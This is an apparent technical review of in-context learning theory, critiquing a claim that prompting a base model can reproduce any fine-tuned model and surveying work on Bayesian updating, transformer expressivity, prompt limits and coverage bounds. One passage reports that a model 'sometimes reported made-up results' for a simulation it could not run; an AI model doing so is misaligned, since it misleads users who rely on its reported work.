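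Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on models of the time, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model 50 coin flips, had it continue the sequence many times, and checked whether the results lay within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor. Most models passed over 25 further flips, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coin biases. Failures were more common over 100 further flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when given numbers drawn from a bell curve. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite such tests when they argue that AI agents need a separate Bayesian component to make their decisions.

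But a model can fail an exact test and still be close to Bayesian. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that sensitivity to order rules out exact equivalence, and proposes measuring how much longer the model's code length (total negative log probability) is than a Bayesian predictor's. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.75 and a model gives 0.74 or 0.76, depending on the order of earlier flips. The model isn't Bayesian, but its error adds only about 0.0003 nats per flip on average, or 0.03 nats over a hundred flips.

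Failures can also be temporary. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then became stable, as the martingale property requires. On a set of common-sense questions, however, the stable distribution scored only 50%, while the model scored 78% when asked once. Putting five separately sampled answers in the prompt beforehand reduced the drift and brought the score back to 78%.

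### How far models move with the evidence

Coins also allow a direct comparison with the right answer. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, measured the probability of heads in several open models, most with 9 billion parameters or fewer. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Telling a base model how often the coin landed heads made little difference, and it still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Example flips in the prompt worked better, and as few as three brought the models much closer to the right distribution, though even 100 didn't bring them all the way.

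To see how the models updated, Gupta and colleagues changed the coin's bias from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through a sequence of 100 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating gave curves of the right general shape, but a version that gradually discounts older flips fitted much better, in some cases almost perfectly. Discounting is sensible if the coin might change, but if it doesn't, the error never disappears. For example, if each flip counts for 5% less with every new one, the model effectively relies on about the last 20 flips. For a coin with bias 0.75, its probability of heads will then be wrong by 5 or 6 percentage points on average, however long the prompt is. The theorems depend on the model converging as it sees more examples, which such a model would not do.

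Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the models' initial bias, not to how they update. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found that the updates could also be the wrong size. They tested seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, by revealing 100 flips one at a time in a conversation. The models usually updated in the right direction, and larger ones separated the coins more clearly. But smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while larger ones frequently went too far towards 0 or 1. Showing all the flips in a single message changed the results, especially for small models, so the format accounts for part of the error.

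An overconfident model can still pass the test in Theorem 1. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and the model gives heads a probability of 0.95, the model's most likely answer is correct, but the TV is 0.20 and the model would produce tails only a fifth as often as it should.

### Recognising the task without acting on it

Real models may infer the right concept and still give wrong answers, whereas in Xie and colleagues' account the right concept leads to the right answers. Samanta and colleagues had models read a user's ratings of 50 films, infer which of four types the user belonged to, and predict their rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their predictions did not reliably improve to match. Some error was unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian predictor used the full distributions.

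Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, had a model recommend one of three flights, learn which one the user preferred, and repeat this for five rounds. Without fine-tuning, Gemma 2 9B agreed with a Bayesian assistant's recommendations about as often as chance. A version fine-tuned on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time, even though the assistant is sometimes wrong about the user. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version.

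Tsvilodub and colleagues then used simple linear classifiers to estimate each version's beliefs about the user from its internal activity. The version trained on true choices held more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. Giving it the other version's beliefs raised its agreement with the assistant, but not to the other version's level. So Bayesian behaviour can depend on a model's training data, and a model may not fully use the evidence in a prompt even when there is enough of it.

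Models can update probabilities more accurately when they reason in writing before answering. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested five models on invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the initial probability of each class and how likely each result was, and the model had to work out the probability of each class after up to six experiments. Without reasoning, all five models were far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. On average, they gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. With reasoning, the KL divergence between the three newer models' answers and the correct posterior was close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program.

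In Filbry and colleagues' experiment, the prompt contained the whole statistical model, and the reasoning models applied Bayes' rule to it step by step, whereas in the theorems the model's next-token probabilities adjust to the examples without any explicit calculation. An ordinary prompt with a few examples does not state the possible tasks or their probabilities. Explicit calculation can also fail. In a harder version of the protein task, the posterior had no exact formula, and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly determined that it needed a simulation, but it could not run one and sometimes reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues gave it access to Python, it wrote and ran the simulation, and its KL divergence fell to nearly zero.

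## Can prompting reproduce a fine-tuned model?

Fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computing time, while putting examples in a prompt requires no training. If both gave nearly the same distribution over answers, companies could often skip fine-tuning, and anyone with a base model could obtain the behaviour of its fine-tuned versions. Sharma aims to prove that the two distributions are nearly the same. The conclusion is about as strong as an error bound can be, but most of its strength comes from the assumptions.

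### What the theorem states

Take any model that someone has made by fine-tuning a given base model on pairs of inputs and outputs. By Theorem 1, for any ε above zero there is an inference technique $T$ and a number of examples $N$ such that, for every prompt $x$,

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, T),\; P_{\text{fine}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

An inference technique is a way of using the base model without changing its weights. The one in the proof lists $N$ examples from the fine-tuning data before $x$. Sharma adds that ε should shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$ for typical tasks.

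If this held with ε = 0.01, then on any prompt the prompted base model would refuse, state falsehoods and leak secrets at rates within one percentage point of the fine-tuned model's. The theorem assumes that the base model has unlimited context length and computing power, that the fine-tuning dataset is available, and that transformers are Turing-complete, meaning that with suitable weights they can carry out any computation a computer program can.

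Four more theorems give the number of examples needed, ignoring constant factors. Here $V$ is the vocabulary size and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

| Task | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Next token in each of $m$ contexts | $\frac{mV}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{\delta}$ |
| Answer of $l$ tokens, with examples chosen to suit the context | $\frac{l\log V}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ |
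| Linear yes-or-no classification with $d$ input variables | $\frac{d}{\varepsilon}$ |
| The same, with examples chosen to resemble each input | $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{1}{\delta}$ |

Sharma works out the first row for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 contexts, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. Each context needs 50,000/0.1² × ln(10,000), or about 46 million examples, which makes 4.6 billion in total. The largest context window that Sharma mentions holds a million tokens. Even if each example were only one token long, the prompt would fill 4,600 such windows.

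Sharma describes this as the worst case and suggests retrieving only the examples that resemble the query. But the examples for a single context would still fill 46 windows. For 100-token answers, the second row gives about half a million examples, or 50 million tokens. Only the classification tasks fit comfortably in a window, with around 500 examples for the last row.

### Where the proof falls short

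The proof begins by showing that a program can compute the fine-tuned model's most likely answer. That isn't enough to bound TV, because two models with the same most likely answer can have very different distributions. The proof is easy to fix, because the fine-tuned model is a finite network and a program can compute all its probabilities the same way.

The next step is harder to repair. Sharma argues that since transformers are Turing-complete, the base model can simulate any program, including one that computes the fine-tuned model's answers. But Turing completeness means only that for every program, there are weights with which a transformer runs it, not that one set of weights can run every program. A transformer whose weights are all zero belongs to a Turing-complete family, but it has the same output distribution after every prompt. Real base models can do far more, but what a particular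 one can do depends on its training.

A base model that could run any program would still need the program in its prompt. The direct way to describe a fine-tuned model is to list its weights. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 15.6 bits, so listing a billion 16-bit weights would take about a billion tokens. The prompt in the proof contains examples instead of the weights, so Turing completeness does not show that the base model will learn the right distribution from them.

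Sharma relies on the idea that in-context learning is Bayesian inference, and cites Xie and colleagues for the $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate. However, their theorem concerns only the most likely answer and doesn't give a rate in the number of examples.

The target in their theorem is also the task behind the examples, and a fine-tuned model can differ from that task. Suppose two engineers fine-tune the same base model on the same 10,000 examples. One stops after a few steps, and the other continues until the model has memorised the data. On some prompt, the two models might be 0.5 apart in TV. The examples contain no information about when either engineer stopped, so a base model with all 10,000 in its context has the same distribution for that prompt in both cases. By the triangle inequality, that distribution must be at least 0.25 away from one of the two fine-tuned models.

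The largest gap is that Sharma assumes the error of in-context learning, η, is small. This assumes most of what the theorem was supposed to establish, which is that a base model learns accurately from examples in its prompt. Sharma adds η to ε in all four theorems on sample size, so if η is 0.3, no number of examples will bring the guarantee below 0.3. Sharma guesses, without measuring, that η might be about 0.05 for classifying film reviews and 0.1 for summarising text. Theorem 1 omits η, although its proof uses a corollary with the bound ε + η.

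### What survives

The first sample size in the table is sound as a statement about counting. Suppose we draw $n$ next tokens from the fine-tuned model in one context and estimate each token's probability $p_v$ by its frequency $\hat p_v$. The average absolute error for token $v$ is at most $\sqrt{p_v/n}$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality these errors add up to at most $\sqrt{V/n}$. Changing one draw changes the total error by at most $2/n$, so the total rarely goes far above its average. By McDiarmid's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

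$$\sum_v |\hat p_v - p_v| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{V}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This is the standard result for learning a distribution over $V$ outcomes, where the number of draws grows in proportion to $V/\varepsilon^2$. Sharma's example requires about 5.2 million draws per context, or 520 million in total, so 4.6 billion is sufficient but nine times larger than necessary. If the fine-tuned model assigned probability to only ten tokens in each context, about 5,600 draws per context would be enough.

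The derivation in Sharma's appendix doesn't lead to this formula. It requires the error on every token to be at most ε/V, which gives a sample size proportional to $V^2$, but then replaces $V^2$ with $V$. With $V^2$, the example would need about 260 trillion draws.

Counting is also a poor substitute for fine-tuning because it gives no information about contexts outside the 100 listed. And the draws have to come from the fine-tuned model, so one would need that model to write the prompt.

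The second row, for whole answers, has a more serious problem. Sharma uses a union bound over all $V^l$ possible answers to ensure that each one's estimated probability is within ε of the truth, but TV adds up the errors over all of them. Suppose a model chooses evenly among a million answers and we draw 1,000. No answer's estimated probability will almost certainly be off by more than 0.002, but the TV is at least 0.999, because the estimate assigns zero probability to the answers we didn't draw. Learning a distribution over ten-token answers by counting could take about $10^{49}$ draws at ε = 0.1. A model that generalises from its examples would need far fewer, but how well it generalises is what η measures.

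The $d/\varepsilon$ figure for linear classification comes from work on coresets, which are small subsets of data that can replace the full dataset when training a classifier. Sharma needs the probabilities to be close for every possible input. But if two linear classifiers have even slightly different slopes, some extreme inputs will get a probability near 1 from one and near 0 from the other. The claim therefore needs a limit on the size of the inputs.

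Sharma concedes many of the practical problems. Unlimited context is unrealistic, base models may lack specialised knowledge, and the order and wording of the examples affect the result. Text also violates the assumption that draws are independent. Fine-tuning can learn patterns across a whole dataset, whereas in-context learning infers them from the examples in the prompt. Sharma reports no experiments and calls for tests on standard benchmarks.

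### What Turing completeness requires

One can prove a version of the simulation step with the right logical order, in which a single transformer is fixed first and a prompt is then chosen for each program. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) construct a transformer of fixed size that computes any computable function when its prompt contains the right instructions. The instructions are for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones, which can move along a tape, write a symbol, or jump to another instruction depending on the symbol it reads. The transformer runs the program by writing out each step as text, and a fixed rule then extracts the answer.

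This transformer differs from a real base model in several ways. Qiu and colleagues choose its weights by hand instead of training it. They assume exact arithmetic, which requires a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and the running time. The transformer uses hardmax attention, which draws only on the highest-scoring earlier tokens, while real models use softmax attention, which gives every earlier token some weight. It also always picks the most likely next token, so the theorem covers computing functions, and matching a distribution would need a further argument.

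Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, study more realistic models that use softmax attention and round their numbers. Their transformers can simulate a machine for up to $t$ steps with depth and width that grow with $\log t$ and precision that grows only with $\log\log t$. They calculate that a common 16-bit format is enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. The same kind of rounding can break earlier constructions at short lengths, even with 32 bits. But they build new weights for each machine and time limit, so the result doesn't show that one model can run every program.

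They also stress that training may not find weights that are known to exist. They trained small transformers to imitate a search procedure for solving Sudokus, and the models failed once their written working exceeded a certain length. When the models could replace their working with summaries along the way, they reliably solved very hard puzzles. Larger models could handle longer working, but going from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

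If precision is fixed and inputs can be of any length, Turing completeness fails. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even if it writes out its working. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. In a transformer with $L$ layers, changing one token (other than the last) in a text of $n$ tokens changes the output scores by at most

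$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends on the model. For very long inputs, this is too small for the model to prefer different answers by any fixed margin, so sampling becomes unreliable. Greedy decoding needs no margin, but Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove that a trained model still has probability zero of getting arithmetic right at every length. This assumes that the randomness in training spreads smoothly over possible weights, and that the model has only a limited number of ways to write out its working.

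These results concern texts of unlimited length and may have little effect at practical lengths. For a model with 32 layers and $C = 1$, the bound on the change in scores doesn't drop below 1 until the text is about $10^{68}$ tokens long. A fine-tuned model with a limited context window is also a finite computation, so reproducing it doesn't require Turing completeness. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), relating such results to the behaviour of trained models remains a central challenge.

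Tools and memory can make up for some of these limits. Qiao, Yu and colleagues prove that agents built from suitable fixed-precision transformers, an external memory and a few simple tools are Turing-complete. They also tested language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations, comparing single responses with agents that used the same models but did one operation at a time and stored each result. At 30 operations, the agent was ahead by 23 percentage points with Llama 3.1 8B, 18 with Qwen3 8B and 35 with GLM-4.5-Air. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better or did worse, because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake.

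### Prompts that exist and prompts that people can find

For a base model with fixed weights, a simple counting argument shows a limit on what short prompts can do. Each prompt can make at most one answer more than 50% likely. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are roughly $V^{100}$ prompts of up to 100 tokens and $V^{200}$ answers of 200 tokens, so prompts that short can make almost none of those answers more than 50% likely. Fine-tuning can store a random 200-token password in the model's weights, but a 100-token prompt usually can't make the base model output it reliably. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this limit for hard prompts, which are prompts made of ordinary tokens.

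A longer prompt carries more information, but the query becomes a smaller part of the text and has less influence on the output. Yu and colleagues prove that with a long enough prompt, a transformer gives nearly the same distribution for any two queries of equal length that end in the same token, at least over answers longer than the query. If $N$ such queries all have different right answers, the average loss is at least about $\ln N$. For two queries, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right answers is therefore at most about one half.

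This conflicts with Sharma's claim that the error goes to zero as the prompt and the context grow. Suppose the fine-tuned model answers "Is 91 prime?" with one paragraph of explanation and "Is 97 prime?" with another. Adding examples to the prompt may at first help the base model distinguish the two questions, but eventually it must start to treat them alike. The prompt length at which this happens depends on the model and could be far beyond that of any prompt in use.

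Yu and colleagues use the same dilution effect to show that, for certain sets of queries, no fixed transformer can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. This doesn't contradict the construction by Qiu and colleagues, who design a special transformer. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) shows that a transformer can learn only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, however long the prompt is.

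A suitable prompt may also exist without anyone being able to find it. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of a given maximum length achieves a given loss is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Search programs may still find good prompts in practice, but if a company searches for prompts that unlock a dangerous behaviour and finds none, it can't conclude that none exists.

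A prompt that works on the examples used to find it may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues show that the number of examples needed to guard against this grows in proportion to the prompt's length. By their bound, someone searching all prompts of up to 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 needs about 890,000 examples to be 99% sure that the success rate on new cases is within ten percentage points of the rate on those examples. In the worst case, the number needed does grow in proportion to length, but ordinary searches consider only a tiny fraction of these prompts and may need far fewer examples.

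Soft prompts, which consist of arbitrary vectors, are much more powerful. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, show that even a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights can approximate any function that is smooth in a certain sense. They start from a classical method that predicts a function's value at $x$ from its values $y_i$ at $n$ stored points $x_i$:

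$$\hat f(x) = \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}\,y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x-x_i\|^2/2h^2}}.$$

This is a weighted average in which nearby points count for more, and $h$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Softmax attention also computes an average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai can solve a set of linear equations for prompt vectors that make the network reproduce the formula almost exactly. More vectors allow a closer approximation, but the improvement is slow when the inputs vary along many dimensions. With ten dimensions, using a hundred times as many vectors only about halves the error bound.

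In this construction, the prompt contains all the information about the function, and the network only averages it. So if a prompt makes a model perform a task, that is weak evidence that the model had already learned anything about the task. Sharma interprets the main theorem as showing that fine-tuned abilities are already latent in the base model, but this would not follow even if the theorem were true.

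### Experiments with the same examples

Experiments usually compare how well prompting and fine-tuning work, rather than measuring the total variation distance between the resulting models. They can still show whether the two methods become more alike as the number of examples grows.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares how well 18 base models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, learn artificial languages by each method. Each language was a set of strings that followed a random grammar, so the models couldn't have seen it before. Ghosh and colleagues used the same training strings for both methods and the best settings for each. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a correct string than to an incorrect one that differed by a single edit, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

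Fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. Prompting with up to 32 examples gave model-family averages from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. With the same number of examples, fine-tuning scored higher than prompting in most models, and its lead grew as examples were added, although prompting came close in Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 7B. Prompting results also depended heavily on which tokens the language used, and were worst for tokens that had barely occurred in the model's pretraining.

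Prompting and fine-tuning tied when Ghosh and colleagues changed some of the grammar's rules after learning. Both did well only on the language closest to the original. But on a dataset of ordinary English, fine-tuning generalised better to new kinds of text. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that some models had seen that dataset before. They also note that in several earlier studies where prompting did better, the models were fine-tuned for only a few passes through the training data.

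They also compared the losses of the prompted and fine-tuned versions of each model on the same strings. The correlation was positive but tended to fall as the number of examples grew. So even as both versions got better at the language, their predictions of which strings were likely became less similar. If in-context learning converged to the fine-tuned model, we would expect the correlation to rise.

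More examples can also make prompting worse. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in a prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data, but prompting got worse, and its accuracy dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples. So prompting can be extremely efficient when data is scarce, but its error doesn't necessarily keep falling as examples are added, at $1/\sqrt{N}$ or any other rate.

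Too few examples can also increase the error. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses a simplified transformer without softmax that predicts a number from $d$ input variables. If the model was trained on long prompts and the data has no noise, a prompt with between 1 and $d-2$ examples gives a larger average error than one with no examples. With 20 variables, examples start to help at around 19, or at around 39 if the noise is as large as the signal.

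### When fine-tuning changes more than the task

Fine-tuning can also remove abilities. Lee and colleagues prove that training all the attention weights of their simplified model to answer without examples makes it as good as possible at the new task, but removes its ability to learn from examples. Its error on a different task is then as high as if it always answered zero, however many examples the prompt contains. Training only the value matrix, which determines what information attention passes on, mostly preserves the ability to learn from examples. With 20 variables, the avoidable error is then about 8% of its maximum on the new task without examples, and about 0.2% on either task with unlimited examples.

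A prompted base model keeps its original weights, so it may generalise better to other tasks. But generalising better would make it a worse copy of the fine-tuned model. Sharma's theorem covers every prompt $x$, including prompts that contain examples of another task. To match a fine-tuned model that ignores such examples, the base model would have to ignore them too.

Fine-tuning can also give a model a way to use knowledge it already has. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) illustrate one such use with the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," to which the right continuation is "Greece". The model has to work out from the examples that it should give a country rather than, for example, a date, and then recall the fact. They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial text about 256 subjects with eight facts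 each. The model learned the facts and could complete sentences like those in its training text, but its accuracy on prompts made only of paired examples was close to zero.

After Vasudeva and colleagues fine-tuned the model on such prompts for half of the subjects, it also did well on the other half. The model had already stored those facts but had not learned to retrieve them from such prompts. A list of examples in the prompt therefore could not replace fine-tuning, although a prompt with the familiar wording did retrieve the facts. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, whose training text already contains many such lists.

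Large base models sometimes do better than their fine-tuned versions. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, at sizes from 0.6 billion to a trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 95.4% with eight worked examples in the prompt, and the fine-tuned version solved 91.5%. Without examples, the base version was ahead by almost 33 percentage points.

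On MedCalc, a set of medical calculations, the base version of Kimi K2 solved 76% and the fine-tuned version 70%, again without examples. But the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek V3.1 did better than their base versions. On harder mathematics problems, fine-tuning raised the score of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters from 29% to 67%.

Part of the base models' advantage may come from how Munjal and colleagues generated the answers. They started each base model's attempts with different likely first tokens, which forces variety, but sampled the fine-tuned models' attempts at random. Allowing 20 attempts also hides large differences between distributions. A model that gets a problem right 15% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts, and a model that gets it right 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed. Their scores would be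 nearly the same, although the TV between them on that problem is at least 0.75.

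## Does a closer match mean better task performance?

A small total variation distance (TV) keeps a model's average score close to its target's, but that helps only if the target scores well. On the question about Australia's capital, a model that always answers "Canberra" has a TV of 0.30 from the target, twice that of the model in the earlier example. Yet it scores a perfect 1, while the target averages 0.65.

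For a base model, the target is usually the distribution behind its training text, and developers use the loss to track how closely the model matches it. A lower loss means a smaller forward KL divergence. Whether a lower loss also means better performance depends on the task and on how people use the model.

### From loss to classification

*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) proves a theorem that relates a language model's loss directly to its performance on a task. The task is sorting texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. If the words "This movie is" are added to the end of a favourable review, "good" should be more likely as the next word and "boring" less likely. A linear classifier multiplies the probability of every word in the vocabulary by a weight, adds up the results and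 uses the sign of the total to choose the class.

Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if such a classifier would work well with the true next-word probabilities. More exactly, a task is $(\tau, B)$-natural if some classifier with all its weights between $-B$ and $B$ would have a classification loss of at most $\tau$. One loss they allow is the hinge loss, which is never smaller than the share of texts the classifier gets wrong. If a language model's own loss is within ε of the lowest possible, then some linear classifier on the model's probabilities has

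$$\text{classification loss} \;\le\; \tau + \sqrt{\frac{2B^2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}.$$

Here γ measures how well the training text covers the task. If film reviews make up a thousandth of the training text and are typical of the reviews in the task, γ is 0.001.

The proof replaces the true probabilities with the model's, which changes the classifier's total by at most $2B$ times the total variation distance between them. By Pinsker's inequality, this is at most $B\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The mean KL over the training text is ε. In the worst case, all of this error falls on the film reviews, where the mean KL is then $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

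The bound is weak for realistic numbers. Suppose favourable words have a total probability of 10% after a good review, and unfavourable words have the same after a bad one. The hinge loss reaches zero only when the weighted total is at least 1 in the right direction, so $B$ must be 10. With γ = 0.001 and an excess loss of 0.01 nats per token, the square root is about 45, while a classifier that ignores the review has a hinge loss of 1. Guaranteeing an error rate within ten percentage points of $\tau$ would require an excess loss below $5 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per token.

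Saunshi and colleagues also prove a version that replaces γ with a measure of how the model's errors are actually spread. If the errors don't depend on the kind of text, this measure is close to 1. The square root in the example is then about 1.4, which is still too large to guarantee anything.

Tests gave more support to the assumption that such tasks are natural. A linear classifier using the probabilities that a small GPT-2 model gave to 30 or so relevant words correctly labelled 82.6% of sentences from film reviews, or 85.4% with a suitable prompt added. Fine-tuning the whole model raised these figures to 91.4% and 92.3%. For news articles in four categories, the classifier reached 83.8% without a prompt and 86.1% with one, compared with about 94.5% for fine-tuning. So the model's next-word predictions contain much of the information these tasks need. The theorem doesn't cover tasks in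 which the model has to write a long answer.

### Equal losses, different scores

The theorem gives an upper bound on the classification loss, so two models with the same language-modelling loss can still perform differently within that bound. Xie and colleagues found such cases in experiments on artificial documents, where models had to infer a task from 64 ten-token examples in the prompt. The table gives averages over five training runs for the smallest and largest of three vocabularies.

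| Model | Loss (50-token vocabulary) | Accuracy | Loss (150-token vocabulary) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 1.45 | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 1.28 | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 1.28 | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 1.31 | 99.2% |

Xie and colleagues point to the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers, whose losses are equal while their accuracies differ by 3.5 points. This is weak evidence, because the 95% intervals (±7.1 and ±3.4 points) overlap and the difference disappears with the larger vocabulary. The LSTM is much clearer evidence, because with the small vocabulary it was 11 points more accurate than the 16-layer transformer, with an interval of ±1.1 points, despite a slightly worse loss and about a quarter as many parameters.

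A large difference in loss still mattered, as the 4-layer transformer shows. But the loss is an average over ordinary documents, which looked little like the prompts, so a model's skill at reading them has little effect on its loss. Xie and colleagues suggest that the LSTM did well because its design resembles the hidden Markov models that generated the data.

### Coverage

The link between loss and performance also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and keeps the one that scores highest. If a program can check the answers, as with a formal proof or code that has to pass tests, the model only needs to produce good answers often enough that one is likely to appear among the N.

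In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues turn this into a measure called the coverage profile. For a target $P$ and a model $Q$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\,\|\,Q) = \Pr_{x,\;y\sim P}\left[\frac{P(y\mid x)}{Q(y\mid x)} \ge N\right],$$

the share of the target's outputs that the model makes at least N times less likely than the target does. A low value is good. In the earlier example of the two drugs, the model says "No" only 13.5% of the time when it always should. Every answer the target gives is 7.4 times less likely under this model, so its coverage profile is 1 at N = 7 and 0 at N = 8. A single answer is usually dangerous, but a batch of 20 answers contains at least one "No" about 94% of the time. Someone who can recognise the right answer could use this model, while someone who takes the first answer could not.

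Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, and best-of-N sampling draws at least $2M\log(1/\eta)$ outputs. Then the expected score of the best output falls short of the target's expected score by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M + \eta$. With M = 100 and η = 0.01, the bound requires at least 922 draws.

Conversely, for every model and target, some scoring rule makes best-of-N fall short of the target by at least half of $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. One such rule gives 1 to the outputs that the model makes at least 2N times less likely than the target does, and 0 to all others. The chance that N draws include one of these outputs is at most N times the model's probability of producing one, which is at most half the target's probability of producing one. So when coverage is poor, no guarantee can hold across all tasks, although best-of-N may still succeed on a particular one.

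The target in these results should be good at the task, and training text often isn't. But a coverage bound for the text still implies a weaker one for the correct answers in it. If the text contains a correct answer 10% of the time, and the model fails to cover a share ε of the text at level N/10, then it fails to cover at most a share 10ε of the correct answers at level N.

### What KL divergence implies about coverage

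Forward KL is the average of $\log(P/Q)$ over the target's outputs, and the coverage profile is the chance that this same quantity is at least $\log N$. A small average limits how often the quantity can be large. For N above $e$, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(P\,\|\,Q) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

The earlier figure for a 2,000-token answer was 2 nats. For N = 1,000 the denominator is 5.9, so up to 34% of the target's outputs, by probability, could be ones the model produces at least 1,000 times less often than the target does. The coverage profile can come close to this bound. If the target solves a problem 32.8% of the time and the model solves it a thousand times less often, the KL divergence is 2 nats and the coverage profile is 32.8%.

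One can also ask how many draws are enough to bring the shortfall down to some level ε. Up to constants, the answer from this bound is

$$N \approx \exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

For a KL of 2 nats and ε = 0.1, the number of draws is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. If answers are twice as long and the error per token stays the same, the KL is 4 nats and the number rises to about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

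Training may not be able to avoid this growth. For a simple class of models with one adjustable parameter, Chen and colleagues show that whatever method picks a model from the class, there is a target in the class for which, with probability at least one quarter,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) \ge \frac{T}{4n}$$

after training on $n$ sequences of $T$ tokens. With 1,000 sequences of 8,000 tokens, the KL would be at least 2 nats. Judged by KL alone, the number of draws needed would grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

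A model can cover most of the target's outputs well even when its forward KL is very large. Suppose one in a thousand of the target's outputs is a warning about a rare drug interaction, and a model trains on 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of them contains the warning. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives the warning a probability of zero, which makes forward KL infinite. The model still covers the other 99.9% of the target's outputs almost perfectly, so best-of-N loses very little on average. However, best-of-N can never produce the missing warning, which could harm someone who needs it.

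Chen and colleagues prove a similar result in general. If the target is among the models that training can choose from, the coverage profile of the model with the lowest training loss depends on the size of that class and the amount of data, but not explicitly on length. This is because making a training example N times too unlikely raises a model's log loss by $\log N$, so a model that does this to many examples can't have the lowest loss. For the class in the example above, coverage gets worse only with the logarithm of the length.

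The guarantee weakens without realisability, the assumption that one of the candidate models matches the target exactly. Chen and colleagues construct a case with two candidates, one of which is within a small factor of the target on every output. With probability at least one quarter, the other candidate has the lower training loss despite its worse coverage. Their theorem also applies only to the model with the lowest training loss. Ordinary gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train real models, can produce a model whose coverage worsens in proportion to output length. In theory, rescaling each step to limit its size removes this problem.

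### When a lower divergence makes best-of-N worse

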